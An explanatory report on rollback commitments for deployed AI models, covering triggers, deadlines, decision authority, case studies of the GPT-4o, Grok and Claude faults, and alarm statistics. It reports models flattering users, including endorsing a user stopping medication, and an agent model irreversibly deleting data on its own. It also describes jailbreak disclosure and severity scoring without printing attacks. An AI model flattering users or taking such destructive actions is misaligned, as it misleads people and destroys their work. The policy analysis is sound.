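# Rollback commitments for deployed AI systems: triggers, deadlines and decision authority

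## What a rollback commitment has to state

A rollback commitment is an AI developer's advance statement of which serious problems after release will require it to return a system to an earlier version, how quickly it must do so, and who decides. Rollbacks are ordinary practice in software, and AI developers use them too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and restored the previous version. A commitment lets people outside the company know beforehand what should happen and tell afterwards whether it did. This requires exact wording and a developer that still controls the model.

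### Who holds the model

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers the developer sets during training that turn an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents. When a person types a question into an app, or a customer's program sends one through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another), the model runs on those computers and only the answer comes back. Users never have a copy of the model, so if the developer directs incoming requests to an older set of weights, every user gets the older version from then on without installing anything.

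The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of different degrees of access to AI models. People can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through the company's own application. Anthropic lets customers send requests to Claude 4 from their own programs. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it a little more on their own data. In all these cases the developer can still change or remove the model. Meta and DeepSeek cannot do this with Llama 4 and R1, because anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, and no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies.

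OpenAI has also published weights for its gpt-oss models. It does not offer these models through its API; users download the files from the hosting site Hugging Face and run them on their own or rented machines. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card* states that determined attackers could train the safeguards away, and that the company could neither add new ones nor revoke access. If OpenAI found a serious fault in gpt-oss, it could still publish a corrected version and ask people to switch.

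Hosting sites can still delete a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person will find a copy elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced by two organisations including the Chinese developer Z.AI, takes much the same position. If a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the framework offers only responses by the wider ecosystem. A developer can, however, delay publishing the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last, so a rollback was possible until that final step.

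### The range of measures after release

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five groups of actions a developer can take when it discovers a danger in a model that people are already using. The paper was written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and covers only models whose developer still controls access.

| Group | Examples | What users keep |
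|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking individuals or groups; serving only an approved list | Everyone not blocked keeps the full model |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to outside services, on the number of users or applications | The full model, less often |
| Limits on features | Filters on outputs; a smaller context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once); no fine-tuning; less autonomy | A weaker version of the service |
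| Limits on uses | A ban on high-stakes applications; versions narrowed to one task; no web browsing or other tools | The model for the remaining purposes |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market; cutting the power; destroying the model; a moratorium until an independent review | Nothing, unless the developer supplies a substitute |

A developer can combine these measures and apply them by hand or let software trigger them. Limits of any kind are restrictions because the model stays in service, whereas removing it from the market is a withdrawal.

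This scheme has no row for rollback, which appears instead as a way to soften other measures. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree on fallbacks with customers whose work is safety-critical, such as a previous model, ordinary software or human operators. In their example of a pathogen threat, the developer keeps the current model available to an approved list of safety-critical users and moves everyone else back to the previous generation. Rolling back a whole model is best understood as two measures, removing one version and supplying an older one. Rollback is appealing because shutdown without a replacement can break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and in some industries it could lead to deaths.

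Developers can also roll back a setting without changing the weights. In one scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, then finds people using the extra capacity to run swarms of AI agents for political destabilisation and trade-secret theft. The company brings back a limit on prompts. On the list this counts as a limit on frequency, but it also returns the service to an earlier state.

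A newer catalogue, *Beyond Training* (2026), covers the platform that runs the model. Its measures include slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version and terminating the platform. Rollback is again an addition to the list. Engineers could build it from existing deployment tools, so the technical means are less of an obstacle than the organisation around them.

O'Brien and colleagues divide that organisation into four stages, adapted from a US government guide to computer security incidents:

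- **Preparation:** the developer works out possible threats, sets triggers, assigns authority and arranges fallbacks.
- **Monitoring:** staff and software watch the model in use and sort real incidents from false alarms.
- **Execution:** the response team judges the severity, applies the measure and informs customers and authorities.
- **Follow-up:** the developer repairs and tests the model, decides whether to bring it back, and looks for the reason why nobody caught the fault earlier.

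A rollback commitment is made during preparation, and its terms govern the later stages of incident response. Nearly three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called responses to AI incidents "fragmented and sometimes improvised" and recommended exercises to clarify who has the authority to decide.

### Two meanings of "exception"

The word "exception" causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings with opposite effects. Programmers use it for an event that interrupts the normal run of a program and requires a response, while lawyers use it for a case that a rule does not cover. A developer that promises to withdraw a model "in exceptional circumstances" is using the programmer's sense. If it reserves the right to depart from its policy "in exceptional circumstances", it is using the lawyer's sense, and is released from its duty in those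 circumstances.

Using two separate terms avoids confusion. A *critical exception* is an event outside normal operation severe enough that the commitment requires action. A *carve-out* is a case in which the commitment allows the developer not to act. "Critical exception" has no settled meaning in AI policy, so a developer that uses the phrase has to list the events it covers.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, suggests that early voluntary safety commitments could include a carve-out called an "escape clause", which would let a company stop complying if a non-complying rival is close to building more capable models. The argument for such a clause is that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind reckless ones. But the company invoking it judges for itself how close the rival is, and has strong commercial reasons to decide that the rival is close. A commitment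 therefore needs to define its carve-outs as exactly as the duties they limit.

Service contracts often guarantee customers that the service will work for a minimum percentage of the time. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write carve-outs for exceptional scenarios into these contracts. Without them, a developer would be under pressure to put a dangerous model back into service to meet the guarantee. A pathogen incident would then be both a critical exception under the rollback commitment and a carve-out under the customer's contract, so both clauses need to define the incident in the same way.

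### The five parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has this form:

> If event E occurs, role R starts action A within time T1 and finishes it within time T2, and V checks the result.

A rollback commitment has to state five things: the triggering event, the role that decides, the action, the deadlines and the check. This extends the "if-then commitment" described in the Carnegie Endowment's primer, under which a model with capability X must have risk mitigations Y in place. Specifying the capability and the mitigations is enough before release, because a developer whose mitigations are not ready can wait. After release, the harm continues while people deliberate, so the commitment also has to specify who decides and how long they may take. The primer presents if-then commitments as a tool mainly for risks that people can prevent, rather than those they respond to.

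Suppose a company announces: "We will roll back promptly in critical cases." The sentence is invented, and so are the figures in this fuller version of it:

> If our testers reproduce a jailbreak that gets the current version to give usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, the security duty manager starts moving all users to the previous version within one hour. After six hours, no user receives answers from the faulty version. A team outside the product division confirms this from the traffic records and tests that the jailbreak fails on the previous version.

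(A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.)

The phrase "critical cases" did not specify which event would trigger a rollback, so the company could decide after the fact whether a case had been critical, with its revenue at stake. Under the fuller version, an outsider with access to the test results could tell whether the trigger had been met. Both deadlines run from the moment the testers succeed, so slow testing would delay both. A company could instead start them at the first credible report, though this would cause more false alarms.

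The commitment also has to state who "we" is. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks who inside an organisation can stop a running system, rather than only recommend stopping it, and insists that the answer be a named person or body. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model begins hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night. By five in the morning the security team understands that something has broken in, but the chief executive and the head of information security are asleep. The team's leader consults the response plan, sees that the situation warrants a shutdown without further approval, and orders it. If the plan had said only that "we" will act, the leader would have had to wake someone or risk acting without authority. Developers' published safety frameworks are clearer about who may release a model than about who owns its risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier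 Safety Frameworks* (2025), six developers scored well for stating who decides whether a model may be deployed and on what basis, but only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners.

A rollback commitment has to state which version users will return to and which users it covers. An older model may share the fault. In the night-time scenario, the developer refuses to substitute any earlier model until it has checked whether that model would behave the same way. A partner company may also hold its own copy of the weights and serve its own customers from it. O'Brien and colleagues want a developer to bind such partners to its decisions, because a rollback only on the developer's own machines would miss those customers.

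"Promptly" could refer to when a rollback starts or when it finishes, and a rollback can start on time but still take a long time to complete. In the same scenario, an automatic cut-off takes effect when users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. Almost everyone loses access at once, but a small list of essential customers keeps it, and about 15% of their requests continue to produce unrelated answers until the full shutdown. The response starts almost immediately but finishes hours later.

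The vague promise included no check, so the public would have only the company's word that the faulty version is gone and that its replacement is sound. The team in the fuller version still works for the company, so a stricter commitment would name an outside auditor.

A precise commitment can still allow for dangers that nobody listed. O'Brien and colleagues expect such gaps because the models are so general and change so fast, and they want staff to be able to act even when no preset threshold has been met. The company can add that the duty manager may also order a rollback for any other danger that seems comparably grave. This clause may sometimes interrupt customers' service unnecessarily, but it doesn't weaken the duty to act in the listed cases, whereas a clause allowing the manager to do less than the commitment requires would.

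### Promise, plan and legal duty

The fuller wording could appear in an internal manual, on the company's website or in a statute, and where it appears determines who can enforce it against the company.

A company's managers and board enforce a plan internally. They can discipline an employee who ignores it, but they can also rewrite it overnight without telling anyone. Customers and the public may never see it. Engineers can build some of its steps into the software, such as the 3% cut-off, so that nobody has to enforce them.

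Outsiders can cite a public promise when a company breaks it, but mostly they can only complain or take their business elsewhere. If the promise is part of a contract, the customer can sue, and a consumer-protection authority might treat a broken promise as deception. The pledges AI companies have made to governments are also largely of this kind. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, several leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. The Carnegie Endowment's primer had already argued that voluntary commitments are useful for trying out ideas, but shouldn't be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the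 long run.

A regulator or a court can impose penalties for breach of a legal duty, but much depends on what the law requires. O'Brien and colleagues cite US rules from other industries. Financial institutions must have a written incident response plan, and applicants for a nuclear operating licence must submit emergency plans. Those provisions require a plan to exist. A rule for health-care organisations also requires action. They must respond to security incidents and mitigate the harm "to the extent practicable", but the rule sets no deadline.

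In *Deployment corrections*, a short summary of the earlier work, O'Brien (2024) suggested that lawmakers could require AI developers to maintain response plans and show them to the relevant agencies. He also raised the possibility of requiring developers to keep control over access to their models. That rule would be much more contentious, since it would prevent developers from publishing their models' weights.

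## How a deployed model is rolled back, and how long it has taken

Engineers have to carry out a rollback commitment on a service that millions of people are using. They find the faulty part, restore the previous version, assign servers to it, move users over, deal with conversations already under way, and check that no one still gets answers from the faulty version.

### From the fault to the last user

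A service such as ChatGPT or Claude has several parts that engineers can change separately. The model's weights produce the answers. The system prompt shapes tone and behaviour through instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Safety classifiers are smaller models that screen questions and answers and block some of them. Routing software decides which model, on which machines, handles each request. Fixing a fault in the system prompt only requires changing text, whereas fixing one in the weights requires putting a different model on a fleet of machines.

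When several changes are released together, engineers can easily blame the wrong one. In April 2026 Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, along with an instruction in Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited the length of the model's messages. Code quality fell. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers found the cause by removing lines of the prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Rolling back to Opus 4.6 would not have fixed the problem, because both models received the same instruction.

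A rollback requires the complete old version, including its prompt, classifiers and settings. Customers often have less to go back to than the developer does. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest gave programmers the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to bring its improvements to a dated model, which is a fixed copy. Wu (2026) found in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 and had still not published a fixed copy of it. The most recent fixed copy of GPT-4o dates from November 2024.

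Rolling back to an older version also brings back that version's weaknesses. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reported from OpenAI's own documents that the update made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, and that its score on a set of hard health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Rolling back would mean fewer errors but more flattery, so someone has to decide which is worse, preferably before the rollback starts.

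The old version then needs machines to run on, because a large model must be loaded into the memory of specialised chips before it can answer requests. These chips are expensive, so after a release the developer will want to reassign the old version's machines to the new one. A rollback has to reverse this while users keep sending requests. Both versions need machines during the switch, and if there aren't enough, some users will wait or get error messages. The developer could keep the old version loaded for a week or two after each release, but that hardware would mostly stand idle.

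Engineers normally roll back a model in stages, sending a small share of requests to the old version and then a larger share if nothing breaks. This caution is reasonable because a hasty rollback can make things worse, as the trading firm Knight Capital found in 2012. But users who have not yet been moved still get the faulty version. If a developer moves everyone at a steady rate over 24 hours, the average user spends another 12 hours with the fault. That delay may be acceptable if the fault is that a chatbot flatters people, but if the model is giving out instructions for a pathogen, the developer would do better to switch it off first and then bring up the old version.

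Open conversations complicate a rollback. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a server has handled a request, follow-up messages will probably go to the same server. With such routing, a conversation that began on the faulty version may stay there unless engineers move it to the previous one. Even then, the previous version receives the conversation so far as input, including the faulty answers, and may produce similar ones.

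ChatGPT can store notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and restoring an earlier model does not erase them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A developer could delete every note stored while the faulty model was in use, but users would lose harmless notes as well.

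Finally, someone has to confirm from the traffic records that no request reaches the faulty version, and a model can be in use in unexpected places. According to Infobae, GPT-6 Luna also replaces GPT-6 for customers on the paid Plus and Pro plans who have used up their messages, so a rollback limited to free accounts would miss them. Anthropic serves Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms as well as its own. Parts of a product may also run on customers' computers. Anthropic repaired one fault in Claude Code with a new release, and users who had not yet updated presumably still had the fault.

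### What a rollback leaves behind

By the time a developer rolls back a model, some customers have adjusted their prompts to the new version or fine-tuned it. A fine-tuned copy may contain the same fault, and if so it has to be withdrawn too. Even a repair can disrupt this work. When Anthropic corrected an error in how Claude picks its words, it warned that in rare cases users might benefit from readjusting a setting that limits the choice to more likely words.

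Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with access to a user's files and accounts, are a harder case because restoring an earlier model does not undo their actions. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* described two reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released OpenAI model, had irreversibly deleted data on its own. An OpenAI employee wrote that he had never seen anything like it, although the company's documentation of the model described a comparable case. Restoring the previous model would have stopped the new one from deleting more data, but the lost files could have been recovered only from a backup.

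### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update is the best-documented rollback of a large model's weights. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores given to the model's answers in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy (the habit of flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say).

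Before launch, the update did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group and compares the results. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

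The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and gave a harsher account. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone found the new version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because users came back more often. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* also cites the Times report as saying that managers overruled the team. This account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

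OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, it was clear by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, a quick fix meant to remove much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The company has not disclosed how much of that time it spent finding computing capacity. By late Tuesday every user had the older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

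OpenAI published no figures on how well the Sunday prompt change worked, so I don't treat it as the end of the episode.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some took its advice on serious matters. Infobae cites a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. The Decoder noted that the restored version also had sycophancy problems.

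### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated software that prepares those posts for the bot, and the update added a set of outdated instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

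Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes most of xAI's statement. Staff noticed Grok's offensive answers on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. They disabled the bot on X at about three that afternoon, after the update had been live for 16 hours, so Grok kept answering for at least about three hours after they noticed. By the night of 11 July xAI had removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, and Grok later resumed posting.

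xAI thus switched the bot off and repaired it afterwards, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout. Switching off ended the exposure on X without any need for a working older version, but it left users there with no Grok at all. The cause of the fault is also awkward for anyone planning rollbacks. A developer has to keep old versions in order to return to them, and here the running system picked up old instructions by mistake.

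The problem partly returned a week later. When asked for its surname, the new model, Grok 4, searched the internet, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and used it in its answer. xAI changed the prompts again, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded on his blog.

### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic traced complaints about Claude's answers to three separate faults in the software and settings that run its models, and the case involved no new model.

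From 5 August, routing software sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change by Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Some people got bad answers repeatedly because the software tended to send follow-up requests to the same servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

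On 25 August, a wrong setting on other servers began putting stray characters into answers, such as Thai words in reply to an English question. A change to how Claude picks its next word then triggered a hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Anthropic dates this change to both 25 and 26 August. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking the error, but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

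Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The faults also affected different models on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routine change.

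Anthropic rolled back the setting that caused the stray characters on 2 September. It rolled back the word-choice change for the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the error there. It fixed the misrouting with new code released on 4 September.

The date the misrouting ended depends on whether one counts the start or the completion of the correction's release. An early notice, which Willison (2025) copied in *Anthropic status* on 9 September, listed the misrouting as resolved and dated it from 5 August to 4 September. According to the later post-mortem, Anthropic began releasing the correction on 4 September. The correction covered Anthropic's own platform and Google's by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. On 12 September, Anthropic wrote on its public incident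 page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had deployed mitigations for every fault and saw no ongoing issues. Few requests may still have been misrouted by then, since the share on Google's platform had never reached 0.0004%. But anyone using the early notice to check a completion deadline would have been wrong by at least twelve days.

### Where the time went

All durations in the table start when the fault first reached users. The dates come from OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's statement as quoted by Engadget.

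| Fault | Detected | Decision to reverse | Reversal started | Reversal finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery, from 24 April | About 3 days | Not disclosed | 4 days (prompt changed after 3) | About 5 days |
| Grok: outdated instructions, from 7 July | 1 to 13 hours | Not disclosed | 16 hours (bot disabled) | Old code removed within 4 days; exact time not disclosed |
| Claude: misrouting, from 5 August | Exact date not disclosed; investigation opened in late August | Not disclosed | 30 days | 42 days; 44 on Amazon's platform |
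| Claude: stray characters, from 25 August | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 8 days | 8 days |
| Claude: word choice, from 25 or 26 August | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9 or 10 days (Haiku 3.5) | 17 or 18 days (Opus 3); Sonnet 4 not disclosed |

According to OpenAI, detecting the problem with GPT-4o took about three days, longer than starting the rollback (one day) or completing it (one day). If the New York Times' sources are right, staff had recognised the model's flattery before the launch, and getting the company to act took longest. For Claude's misrouting fault, detection was the longest stage, at roughly three weeks or more, and the correction then took twelve to fourteen days to reach every platform. Anthropic gave too few dates to show which stage took longest for its other two faults. If staff noticed the problem with Grok after seven in the morning, detection took longer than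 the decision to switch the bot off, but the repair may have taken longer than either.

Three cases are too few to establish a typical time. All three companies gave their explanations after public complaints, and a quick, quiet rollback would leave no such record. Anthropic had dealt with an earlier fault in two other models that lasted 56.5 hours, according to Willison. Users could also see these faults, which appeared as flattery, insults or gibberish. A jailbreak that a few people exploit in secret might go unnoticed for much longer, or a researcher might report it within the hour.

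However, slow detection recurred at Anthropic. In spring 2026 the company reversed or repaired three changes to Claude Code after 34, 15 and 4 days. In the 34-day change, Anthropic deliberately reduced the model's reasoning to make it answer faster, then reversed this after users objected. The 15-day fault removed Claude's earlier reasoning from any session left idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. The company had promised more sensitive tests after the 2025 faults. This time it added more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release.

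### What users lose when a model goes

A developer could save time by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then sometimes withdraw a model that people rely on and that has little wrong with it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, and users protested immediately. That removal was part of an upgrade rather than a response to an emergency.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users complained, but accounts differ on how quickly. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed course within 24 hours, whereas SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) dates the announcement to Tuesday 12 August. One may refer to OpenAI's first promise and the other to the model's actual return. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following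 GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceding that the company had underestimated how much users valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model's warmth.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on X. About 13% described practical dependence on GPT-4o, and about 27% described emotional attachment to it. One person who used the model in a creative business wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow". Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), which suggests that people also resented how OpenAI made the change. However, the posts came from only 381 accounts, and all carried the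 protest's hashtag.

Wu collected a much larger set, 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% argued that no other model was an adequate substitute. A fallback that works technically may therefore still be inadequate for some users. Wu's sample has the same bias as Lai's, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Both studies can show what kinds of harm some users report, but not how many users a withdrawal harms.

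OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice and reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Protest on X still reached its highest level in Wu's data, and a petition drew more than 20,000 signatures, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). OpenAI also lets organisations that rely on older models re-enable some of them for a limited period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. A developer withdrawing a model because of a dangerous fault could not offer advance notice or continued access to the faulty version.

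A developer can withdraw a model version before people come to depend on it. OpenAI rolled back the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o after about five days in service. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself in August 2025, the model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days.

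## Which events should trigger a rollback

Engineers can't start a rollback until someone decides that a fault is bad enough to justify one. A developer can make much of that decision in advance by writing triggers into its commitment. It can set a limit on a measured rate, such as severe outputs per hour, and promise to roll back if the rate stays above the limit for a set time. It can also list single events that are enough to trigger a rollback, and name experts whose judgement is enough regardless of the measurements.

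### Rates, single events and expert judgement

A trigger based on the rate of bad outputs can catch faults that look like ordinary mistakes when seen one at a time. Nobody could have told from one poor answer that Anthropic was sending Claude requests to the wrong servers, but a rising share of poor answers might have shown it. This kind of trigger only works for problems the developer already measures, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update. If twice as many people use a model, severe outputs per hour will roughly double without any fault, so a limit per million requests is safer than one per hour. Rates don't help with rare catastrophes, because one set of working instructions for a pathogen would barely change an hourly average.

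A single-event trigger suits that case because the duty to act begins as soon as testers reproduce the jailbreak, or an agent wipes a customer's files without being told to, with no wait for statistics. But the trigger covers only events that someone thought to list, and it fails if nobody reads the reports. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Google's form for marking an answer as unsafe has no place to describe the method that produced it.

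Developers can also make the list of triggers too broad. A developer that promised to roll back for any universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of harmful request, might have to withdraw a new model on its first day, and would probably abandon the promise soon afterwards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the US think tank CNAS, reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

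Experts can catch dangers that nobody listed or measured, as OpenAI's testers arguably did when GPT-4o "felt" slightly off to them. But they usually work for the company, which can bias their judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said that its thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Experts can also call for a rollback too readily if they expect more blame for a missed disaster than for an unnecessary outage. A developer can reduce both pressures by naming the experts in advance, having them record their verdict before anyone tells them what a rollback would cost the company, and requiring written reasons from any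 manager who overrules them.

### How many false alarms to accept

Suppose monitoring normally finds two severe outputs an hour. (The figures in this example are invented.) Some hours will bring five or six by chance, even when nothing is wrong. If the outputs occur independently of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding exactly *k* in an hour when the average is λ:

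> P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With an average of two an hour, the probability of eight or more in a given hour is about 0.0011. A year has 8,760 hours, so an alarm set at eight would go off about ten times a year without any fault. An alarm set at ten would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years.

Suppose a bad update raises the average fivefold, to ten an hour. The alarm set at eight would go off within the first hour 78% of the time, and the alarm set at ten would do so 54% of the time. The table also includes two other rules and shows how long each would take, on average, to detect only a doubling.

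| Alarm rule | False alarms a year | Fivefold rise caught in the first hour | Caught within two hours | Average wait to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more in an hour | 10 | 78% | 95% | 20 hours |
| 9 or more in an hour | 2 | 67% | 89% | 47 hours |
| 10 or more in an hour | 0.4 | 54% | 79% | 5 days |
| 6 or more in each of two successive hours | 2 | 0% | 87% | 26 hours |

The two-hour rule can't detect anything in the first hour, which would be unacceptable for a fault that could kill people. It works well for small, persistent faults, because it gives about as many false alarms as a limit of nine in a single hour but takes only a little over half as long to detect a doubling.

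In practice, alarms would go off more often than these figures suggest, because severe outputs aren't independent. One person with a working jailbreak may produce dozens in an hour, and traffic rises and falls over the day. A developer should therefore test its trigger limits on its own past records before making any commitment. None of these rules helps if the monitoring software fails to recognise the outputs as severe; for example, the count would stay at two if a new jailbreak also evaded detection.

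### When a rollback is worth its cost

How many false alarms a developer should accept depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour looking at the records, ten false alarms a year are cheap. If every alarm moves millions of users to an older model, they are expensive. The break-even rule is to roll back when

> p × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that the harm will happen if the version stays in service, *H* is the size of the harm, and *C* is the cost of the rollback. If a rollback would cost $2 million and the fault could do $100 million of damage, the developer should roll back once the probability exceeds 2%. *H* should include only harm that the rollback would prevent, so if the earlier version has the same fault, *H* is zero and the developer needs a different remedy.

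The limit also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose the model has four genuine fivefold faults a year and the alarm eventually catches them all. With the limit at eight, about fourteen alarms will sound each year, so each has a 29% chance of being real. An immediate rollback is then justified only if the harm it would prevent in the case of a real fault is at least 3.5 times the disruption it would cause. With the limit at ten, 91% of alarms are real, and the harm needs to be only 1.1 times the disruption.

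Lowering the limit from ten to eight catches each genuine fault about 34 minutes sooner on average. The fault produces eight extra severe outputs an hour, so the lower limit prevents 4.5 of them per fault, or 18 a year, but causes about nine more false alarms a year. If every alarm led to a rollback, the lower limit would prevent about two severe outputs for each extra unnecessary rollback. That clearly justifies the extra rollbacks if the outputs are instructions for a pathogen, but not if they are insults. A developer that doesn't know which kind it will face can use the lower limit to trigger a quick check or a restriction, and the higher one to trigger a rollback.

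The rule is harder to apply than it looks, for two reasons. First, the developer bears much of *C*, in lost sales and angry customers, while most of *H* may fall on people who have never used the model, so a company that counts only its own losses will roll back too rarely. Second, nobody knows *p* even roughly for the worst harms. If a rollback costs $10 million and the possible harm is $10 billion, the break-even probability is one in a thousand, and reasonable experts could easily disagree about whether the true figure is above or below that. A listed event is the better trigger in such cases, because people can agree on whether it has happened without agreeing on the probability of harm.

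### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

A trigger such as "a severe jailbreak" needs an agreed measure of severity. In July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak was, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its strongest models for cyberdefence. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

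Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could already do the same with existing tools or other models | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
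| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

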